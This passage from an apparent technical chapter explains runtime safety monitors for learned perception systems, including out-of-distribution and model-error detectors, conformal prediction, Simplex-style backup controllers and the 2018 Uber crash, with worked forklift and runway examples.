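Dario and colleagues call model-error detectors out-of-model-scope monitors, because a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. Contrary to common usage, they count most published out-of-distribution detectors as model-error detectors. These detectors use signals from inside the model, so an alarm may mean either that the image is unlike the training data or that the model misread an ordinary image.

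### How the monitors work

The operating-domain monitor is the simplest. Dario and colleagues built one for a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image so that a later step can calculate the aircraft's position. The monitor checks that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, and that its roll, pitch and yaw are within set ranges. In service, these six values would come from other instruments, such as GPS and motion sensors. Engineers can verify such rules like any other code, but the rules cover only what the instruments measure. The operating domain also required clear daylight, which this monitor could not check because the dataset had no weather records.

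Their out-of-distribution detector learns its limits from the training images:

1. For each training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1 percent.
4. In operation, calculate the same four properties for each new image and raise an alarm if any of them is outside its limits.

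Checking an image's brightness and edges detects fog or a dirty lens more easily than unusual content. For example, an image of a person bent double behind a trolley can have ordinary brightness and edges.

A distance-based detector uses the features of an image, which are the numbers that a late layer of the network calculates from it. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers run the model on its training images and calculate the average feature vector μ of each class, together with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around it. For a new image with features z, the monitor calculates

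d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

for every class and raises an alarm if even the smallest distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image that differs from the class average by 4 in the first feature has a distance of 4, but the same difference in the second feature gives a distance of only 1. With a threshold of 3, only the first image raises an alarm.

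A box monitor uses ranges of feature values instead of a distance. It divides the training features into groups and stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. These values define one box per group, and the monitor raises an alarm if the features of a new image lie outside every box.

A confidence threshold needs only the model's output. A classifier calculates a score s for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares that add up to 1:

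share of class i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If the forklift's model gives scores of 4, 1 and 0 to "person", "trolley" and "pallet", the largest share is 0.94. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.67. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the first answer and rejects the second. However, the shares compare only the classes the model was trained on, so an object of another kind can still get a share of 0.94 if one score is well above the others. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that such confidence values need careful calibration, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

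Other model-error detectors check whether an output is physically possible. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) predicts the position of each runway corner and how uncertain that prediction is. Because the runway's dimensions are known, the corners can appear only in certain arrangements. A monitor raises an alarm if the predicted corners fit these arrangements worse than normal prediction errors would explain. This check doesn't require the runway's true position, but it can't detect an error that shifts all the corners together into another possible arrangement.

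### Unfamiliar inputs and model errors

Out-of-distribution detection assumes that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed that models often get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. They brightened a set of photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 percent. No particular step marks where the photographs become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one at the first step.

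To measure the other kind of failure, they calculated how a perfect out-of-distribution detector would perform. They paired each of three well-known sets of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 cases. In most of the cases with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, and it missed a larger share in the cases with altered or adversarial images. It missed these errors because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images, which a perfect detector accepts by definition.

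Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably miss a much larger share of a model's errors in service than in a test. Suppose the model misjudges 7 percent of familiar inputs and all unfamiliar ones. If a test contains equal numbers of both, the detector catches 100 of every 107 errors, or 93 percent. If only one input in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about one error in eight.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or model errors. A developer who chooses a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images may therefore miss the one that best detects errors. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose that a monitor should not learn images the trained model misjudges as examples of safe inputs. The model's training data usually contains a few such images, 127 out of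 50,000 for one of their networks. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the proportion of alarms that were justified.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for what a monitor achieves. In the simplest case, where each input counts separately, they are shares of all inputs:

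- **Safety gain** is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm anyway.

Suppose a model processes 10,000 inputs and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the errors and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the correct answers.

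| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The safety gain is 0.9 percent, the residual hazard 0.1 percent and the availability cost 4.95 percent. The monitor reduces the errors to a tenth, but about 85 percent of its alarms are false. A forklift that processed ten images a second would get these 585 alarms in 17 minutes and would be unusable if it braked for each one.

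The ratio of false alarms to caught errors gets worse as the model improves. If the model misjudges only one input in 10,000, the same monitor produces about 555 false alarms for every error it catches. It also becomes harder to show that the monitor works. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 90 percent of model errors, engineers need to test it on 29 errors and have it catch them all, by the same reasoning as for failure-free tests. At one error in 10,000 inputs, they would have to label about 290,000 inputs to find 29.

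Like average accuracy, the residual hazard does not show whether the ten undetected errors are scattered or occur in successive images of the same person.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their landing aid. They used LARD, a public dataset of runway images, most of them generated from Google Earth. Of its 12,212 training images, they kept the 7,868 that lay within the landing limits. They trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, covering 5 different runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, with one runway per image, and deliberately included some images outside the operating domain.

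An image counted as an error if the runway detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. By this strict standard, the runway detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The model-error detector was a box monitor trained only on correct detections. The last column of the table can be calculated from the three before it.

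| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain + out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Operating domain + model-error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
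| Out-of-distribution + model-error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught 48 percent of the errors and each alone caught only about a fifth. However, the three together also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 percent of the errors, so the error rate among accepted images hardly fell. Only the model-error detector did clearly better than chance by itself, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 8 percent of the correct answers. An operating-domain monitor is also justified, though, because the model's test results don't cover images from outside the domain, even those the model gets right.

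In a second experiment, they degraded the test images in five ways at three strengths. These are the results at the greatest strength, as shares of all images.

| Degradation | Errors without a monitor | Out-of-distribution detector: errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Model-error detector: errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
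| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 0% | 38.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The out-of-distribution detector rejected every image under strong brightness, defocus blur or noise, so it missed no errors. Rejecting everything is sensible when most answers are wrong. The detector was less useful in light fog, where it rejected 37 percent of the wrong answers and 41 percent of the correct ones.

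Under strong noise, the model-error detector caught only 6 percent of the errors and rejected 46 percent of the correct answers. A likely reason is that it examines the features of each box the model draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the model draws no box. Such a miss would be the most dangerous error for a function that has to find people.

Dario and colleagues conclude that an out-of-distribution detector should first remove clearly degraded images, and a model-error detector should then judge the rest. They consider the availability of all these monitors too low for safety-critical use. However, they used deliberately simple detectors and synthetic images, so more sophisticated designs may well do better.

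A test on real driving photographs gave similarly weak results. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several monitors to predict a detector's errors from the weather, time of day and image quality. A decision tree and a simple statistical classifier did about as well as a monitor that raised alarms at random. Salvi and colleagues then counted only hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. Their own monitor caught none of these and raised false alarms on 3 percent of the images. A neural network caught about 85 percent but raised false alarms on 77 percent of the images. The percentages are rough because only about a dozen images were hazardous.

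### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that a model's answer is wrong, whereas a threshold only turns a score into an alarm. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea using the example of traffic sign recognition. The wrapper is a separate program that leaves the model unchanged and accounts for three sources of error: the model may fit the data imperfectly, the input may be of poor quality, or the machine may be outside the scope its designers intended.

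Engineers choose measurable factors that affect quality, such as dust or brightness. A decision tree then divides labelled images by these factors into groups, called leaves, with different error rates. For each leaf, the engineers calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate at a stated confidence level, using images that were not used to train the model or build the tree. A second component estimates the probability that the machine is outside its scope, for example from its location. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image and combines that leaf's error limit with the probability of being out of scope.

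For the forklift, suppose the leaf for clear air contains 3,000 images without an error. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.1 percent. The leaf for dusty air contains 400 images with 8 errors, so its limit is about 3.6 percent. If the location data leaves a 0.5 percent chance that the forklift is outside the warehouse, the probability of an error is at most 0.6 percent in clear air and 4.1 percent in dust. With an alarm limit of 1 percent, the forklift would use the model's output only in clear air.

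The estimates are easy to explain to an assessor because each one refers to a named condition and a count of images. But each is an average over a leaf, so if the engineers did not include posture among the factors, the person bent double gets the same low error probability as everybody else in clear air. The boundaries between leaves are also abrupt, so a slight change in dust can multiply the estimate by seven. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses these abrupt changes.

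Researchers evaluate the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) separately reports how much of this score comes from overconfidence, meaning estimates below the observed error rate. Overconfidence matters most for a safety function because an estimate that is too high only reduces availability.

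*CUBICS* (2026) extends the approach to whole systems. Engineers divide the operating domain into situations and specify each component's guarantees for each situation. During operation, the system uses new evidence to update its estimate of the current situation, which determines the guarantees that apply.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it works with any trained model and makes no assumption about how the model's errors are distributed. The software library *PUNCC* implements the usual procedure:

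1. Choose a score that measures how far the model's answer is from the truth, such as the error in a distance.
2. Calculate this score for n labelled examples that the model has not seen in training, called the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure probability.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be no higher than this value.

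Suppose engineers measure the forklift's error in estimating a person's distance on 99 examples and choose α = 0.1. They take the 90th smallest error, say 0.4 metres, and extend every estimate by 0.4 metres in both directions. If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

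The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Successive video frames of one person are not exchangeable, and neither are examples recorded before the warehouse became dustier with cases recorded after. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the coverage may fail when the distribution shifts, unless the method is extended to allow for the shift.

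Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose the air is clear 90 percent of the time and dusty otherwise. Ranges that contain the true distance in 99 percent of clear cases but only 9 percent of dusty ones still meet a 90 percent guarantee. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combined conformal prediction with uncertainty wrappers, and the combination adapted its prediction sets to individual conditions better than the other methods they tested. The wrapper alone gave the most reliable estimates of the probability that a single answer is wrong, since conformal prediction was not designed for that task.

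The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that a user has only one calibrated predictor, and propose a guarantee for that one. When the calibration set is small, that predictor's true coverage can be far from the average. With nine calibration examples and a target of 90 percent, there is a 13 percent chance that it is below 80 percent.

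*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to runway images from LARD. The landing system looks for the runway's corners only inside the predicted box, so the box has to enclose the whole runway. Two YOLO detectors placed their boxes accurately, but very few boxes enclosed the runway completely. Zouzou and colleagues enlarged the boxes by a margin calculated separately for each side. They divided an α of 0.3 equally among the four sides, so each side could fall short in 7.5 percent of cases.

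The enlarged boxes enclosed the runway in 73.9 to 77.1 percent of cases, above the target of 70 percent. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, for boxes roughly 190 to 200 pixels across. The detectors' standard accuracy score fell by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points because some enlarged boxes no longer fitted the runway closely enough.

The guarantee held, but at a level far from any safety target. Pai's limit for a taxiway sign was one failure in 5,000. Applying that limit to the boxes would allow each side to fall short only once in 20,000 cases. This would require at least 19,999 calibration images, but the whole test set had 2,315. For the forklift's limit of one in 200,000, calibrating a single score would need 199,999 independent examples. With fewer, the only valid range is one that includes every possible answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover a runway that the detector misses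 altogether, because there is then no box to enlarge.

### What weakens a monitor

Most monitors need a threshold, and engineers have to set it before they know what will go wrong. They usually calculate the monitor's score for every image in a test set, try each score as the threshold, and keep the one that gives the best result on a chosen performance measure. The threshold therefore depends on what the test set contains. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared thresholds for 24 monitors and nine kinds of problem, such as blur or new objects. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on normal images plus the same problem that later occurred. No method gave comparable results when the problem was not known in advance.

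Adding a broad mixture of other problems to the test set did not make up for the missing knowledge. The scores of right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped, leading to poor thresholds. Dang and colleagues advise engineers who don't know which problems to expect to tune on normal images alone, using a measure that gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct answers. Tuning with the F1 score, another common measure, set the threshold so low in 116 of 864 trials that the monitor rejected everything. Many published results come from monitors tuned on the same problems used to test them, so they probably overstate how well those monitors would handle unexpected problems.

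A monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the model. If the forklift's training images show nobody bent double, the model may turn such a person into features that resemble those of an empty floor. A distance-based detector then raises no alarm, because the features are close to a familiar class. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, developers who use AI in a monitor should therefore consider how independent it is of the model. Engineers should test the monitor on inputs the model actually gets wrong, because the monitor can perform much better on unfamiliar images in general.

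Confident mistakes on familiar inputs are the hardest to detect, even for a monitor with no learned parts. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor in a driving simulator. It checked that any pedestrian within 30 metres had a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the pedestrian detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which puts the true rate below 3.6 percent. The detection rate is high partly because Yang and Wang defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checked.

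In both missed failures, the model had confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so these errors did not violate it. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This rule works in a simulator, which records what every object is. A car on the road would need a separate source of information about the object to apply it.

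## Handing control to a simple verified backup

A monitor's alarm protects people only if a trustworthy controller then takes over. Engineers can often build this controller by conventional means, because stopping a forklift is much simpler than driving it through a warehouse. Crenshaw (2008) traces the usual design to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a switch that selects which one is in control.

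Sha illustrated the principle with a program that sorts lists. A new, fast sorting program may contain any number of errors, as long as the system checks its result and falls back on a slow, verified program when the list is out of order. A machine is harder to protect this way because the system can discard a badly sorted list but can't undo the movement of a forklift that has driven too close to someone. The system must therefore switch to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state.

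The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before an automatic system took over and pulled it out of the dive.

### When the switch must act

Suppose the hypothetical forklift drives at v = 3 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can only brake. The brakes reliably decelerate it at b = 2.5 m/s², so the braking distance is v²/(2b) = 1.8 metres. But the switch checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the sensor and computer need 0.2 seconds to process a measurement, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. If the switch accepts the learned controller's command now and rejects the next one, the brakes take effect τ = 0.6 seconds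 after the present measurement, and the forklift covers another 1.8 metres in that time. If the switch waited until the obstacle was 1.8 metres away, the forklift would hit it at full speed.

The learned controller might also accelerate during those 0.6 seconds, by up to c = 1 m/s². With a margin m of 0.3 metres, the switch may leave it in charge only if the distance d satisfies

d ≥ vτ + ½cτ² + (v + cτ)²/(2b) + m

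The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes act, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Situation | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.9 m |
| Speed of 1.5 m/s | 2.3 m |
| Floor so slippery that the brakes are half as effective | 7.5 m |
| Person walking towards the forklift at 1.6 m/s | 8.1 m |
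| Switch waits one extra second to confirm the danger | 10.6 m |

Longer distances make the forklift less useful. At 4.9 metres, the backup would stop it in front of every pallet the learned controller was about to steer around, so engineers are always tempted to shorten the distance or delay the switch.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the guarantee as a theorem with three assumptions:

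- **A sound check.** If the check accepts an action, the action really does satisfy the safety constraints.
- **An available safe action.** There is a set of permitted states in which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the machine within the set, and the machine starts in one of them.
- **A valid model.** The machine is operating under the conditions for which the engineers established the other two assumptions.

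Every action the machine carries out is therefore safe, because it either came from the learned controller and passed the check, or came from the backup and is safe by the second assumption. The proof doesn't depend on how often the learned controller is wrong. The integrity requirement applies to the sensor, the switch and the brakes, which engineers can assess using established standards.

The theorem covers only one decision at a time. For the machine to stay safe, the check must also reject any action that leads out of the permitted states, even if the action is harmless at that moment. The forklift's condition does this by accounting for the time until the next check.

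A false assumption removes the guarantee, however good the switch's software is. For example, a glass door can deflect a distance sensor's laser beams, so that the check wrongly finds the aisle clear and accepts full speed. If someone steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead, the forklift is outside the permitted states and the backup has no safe action left. Only a lower speed near blind corners would have helped. Aircraft have this difficulty throughout a flight because they cannot stop. If oil on the floor halves the braking force, a switch set to 4.9 metres works as designed, but in the worst case the forklift still hits the obstacle at 2.4 metres per second.

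### Perception Simplex

The check requires the obstacles' locations. If these come from the learned detector, neither controller will avoid a person the detector misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the backup in a self-driving car its own obstacle detector, a conventional program called Depth Clustering.

The program uses a lidar, which measures distances with a rotating stack of laser beams. It starts with the lowest beam and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope stays close to zero on a flat road and rises sharply where the beams meet an obstacle, so the program marks a point as an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

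Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles the program always detects. An obstacle at distance x must be at least kx + b high for detection to be guaranteed, where k and b depend on the sensor and its mounting. For the main lidar in a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, the calculated minimum height stayed below half a metre over the sensor's whole 75-metre range.

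If the lidar program finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the backup brakes fully. It does not brake for obstacles that the learned detector has found, even if the car is about to hit them, so it does not protect against bad decisions about detected obstacles.

The proven range also sets a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the deceleration and L the delay, the highest safe speed is

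v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The assumed delay is optimistic, because in their own measurements the lidar program took up to 0.038 seconds and the fault handling up to 0.010, not counting any wait for sensor data. Those two times together would lower the maximum speed only to 17.4 m/s, but a total delay of half a second, including the brakes' delay, would lower it to 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

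Bansal and colleagues tested the program on real data from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. After checking these by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. By the 3/n rule, this would put the miss rate below about 4 in 10,000, but the same vehicles appear in successive images, so the number of independent trials is much smaller. In simulation, they made the learned detector miss a stationary car ahead. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment.

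The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away and that the air is clean. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze the simulated sensor would reach 10 metres, and the safe speed would be about 44 km/h. In dense fog it would reach one metre, but its lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 metres away. The program needs at least one point on the ground in front of the obstacle, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.

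### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex brakes too often because its backup can't determine which lane an obstacle is in. The backup may treat a parked car beside the lane as if it were as dangerous as one in front. The learned system usually locates the lanes correctly, but safety engineers normally keep such unverified information out of a backup. Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, lets the backup use some of it.

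The design adds two connections between the backup and the learned system. Through the first, the backup sends the learned system the obstacle it missed so that it can plan again. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise, which is safe under the same three assumptions as before. Through the second, the backup receives the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The backup still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

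The second connection needs another condition, which Bansal and colleagues express with a diagram of the dependencies between functions. The backup may use a learned output only if neither that output nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could make the detector miss obstacles and give the backup wrong information at the same time. The condition also excludes functions that use the detector's output, such as the route planner, because they would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

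The guarantee of Synergistic Simplex applies when the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older design, Perception Simplex. In a hypothetical case, a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the backup with probability 0.5. If both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe plan under the paper's formulas is 0.92 without a backup, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex.

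Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But their condition doesn't establish how often both functions fail together, which matters a great deal. They tested the design with TransFuser++, a single network that produces both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates. The condition holds because neither output feeds the other, but an error in the layers that serve both could still corrupt both at once.

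| Ten simulated runs each | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed obstacle in the next lane: runs that completed the route | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for those completed runs | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

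The gain from one completed route to seven is large, even for so few runs. The evidence on safety is much weaker, since ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 26 percent. All the runs took place in clear daylight with stationary obstacles, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that the sensors and the lane detection worked correctly. They tested the connection for new plans separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane.

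Using the lane estimate also changes what engineers have to prove. In Perception Simplex, the guarantee holds despite any error the learned system makes about whether obstacles exist. In Synergistic Simplex, a wrong lane boundary can stop the backup from braking, so the lane detector becomes part of the safety function and needs its own target and evidence.

### Learned aircraft taxiing

An early demonstration of the architecture with a neural network involved taxiing aircraft. Boeing's TaxiNet uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a safety architecture that Darren Cofer and colleagues at the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace built around such a system, following an existing industry standard.

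The slides in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) show three conventional monitors, which use inertial sensors, GPS and classical computer vision. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both match the specifications. The proof can't show that the confidence values are right, so the system could still rely on a monitor that has high confidence but is wrong. In the demonstration, the engineers gave the learned component a simulated defect. According to the project's website, Assured Autonomy, the monitors intervened and kept the system safe. This shows that the mechanism works but gives no failure rate.

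Other researchers used the same taxiing task to work out what the check should require. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In many of the simulations, the aircraft started up to 8 metres off and had ten seconds to get within the limit. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the 24-layer network from the rest of the system to find assumptions about the network's estimates that would keep the aircraft on the taxiway and within a permitted angle.

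*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured centreline markings as a possible cause of an aircraft running off the side of the runway. Obscured markings would probably cause the network and a computer vision monitor to fail together, which is a good reason to have the inertial and GPS monitors as well.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft close to another. An automatic backup was meant to prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time as a last resort.

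### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo in automated mode, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the car's system did.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman and the system classifies her as a vehicle; the car is travelling at 71 km/h |
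| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends; the system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel; the car is travelling at 63 km/h |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system also didn't brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

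The delay was harmful, but removing it alone would have changed little. The larger problem was that the check found the danger too late for the brakes to prevent the collision. The system let braking build up no faster than 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking within this limit would still have left an impact speed of about 50 to 55 km/h, or about 35 km/h with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

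The Volvo had an independent emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

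That left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But it also found that people are consistently poor at supervising automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars five months before the crash.

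When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's system switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

### Proofs about the monitor's software

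Since the switch and the backup are ordinary programs, engineers can prove properties of their code. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, November 2026) proves properties of a monitor that supervises a robot working next to people. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The program that runs is the one the proofs describe, so nobody has to show separately that the two agree.

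The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, and an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own response.

| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

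Rashid proved three main properties for every possible input. The monitor never chooses a response that its policy forbids at the current risk level, it lets the robot continue unhindered only when the level is "safe", and it always chooses the least restrictive response allowed. There are only four risk levels, so these properties are easy to confirm by reading the table. The proofs are more useful as protection against coding mistakes, including any introduced in later versions.

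The theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, including dangerous ones. They would still be true if an engineer entered a stopping distance of 0.49 metres instead of the forklift's 4.9. The thresholds have to come from a calculation like the one for the forklift, with measured values for the delays and the brakes.

The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. In one of Rashid's seven test scenarios, nobody is present and the monitor lets the robot continue. If a learned detector supplied that input and missed a person, the monitor would presumably still let the robot continue, without violating any theorem. An independent sensor with a proven detection region, as in Perception Simplex, would address this weakness, but only for the obstacles and weather that its proof covers.

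Rashid's monitor checks each moment separately, so the proofs don't cover how soon the robot must stop after a danger appears or what must happen before it may start again. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data. Before anyone could rely on it, engineers would have to measure the total delay from sensor to brakes, and show that the processor finishes each check in time and that the brakes respond to the monitor's commands.

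## Restricting a model to safe actions

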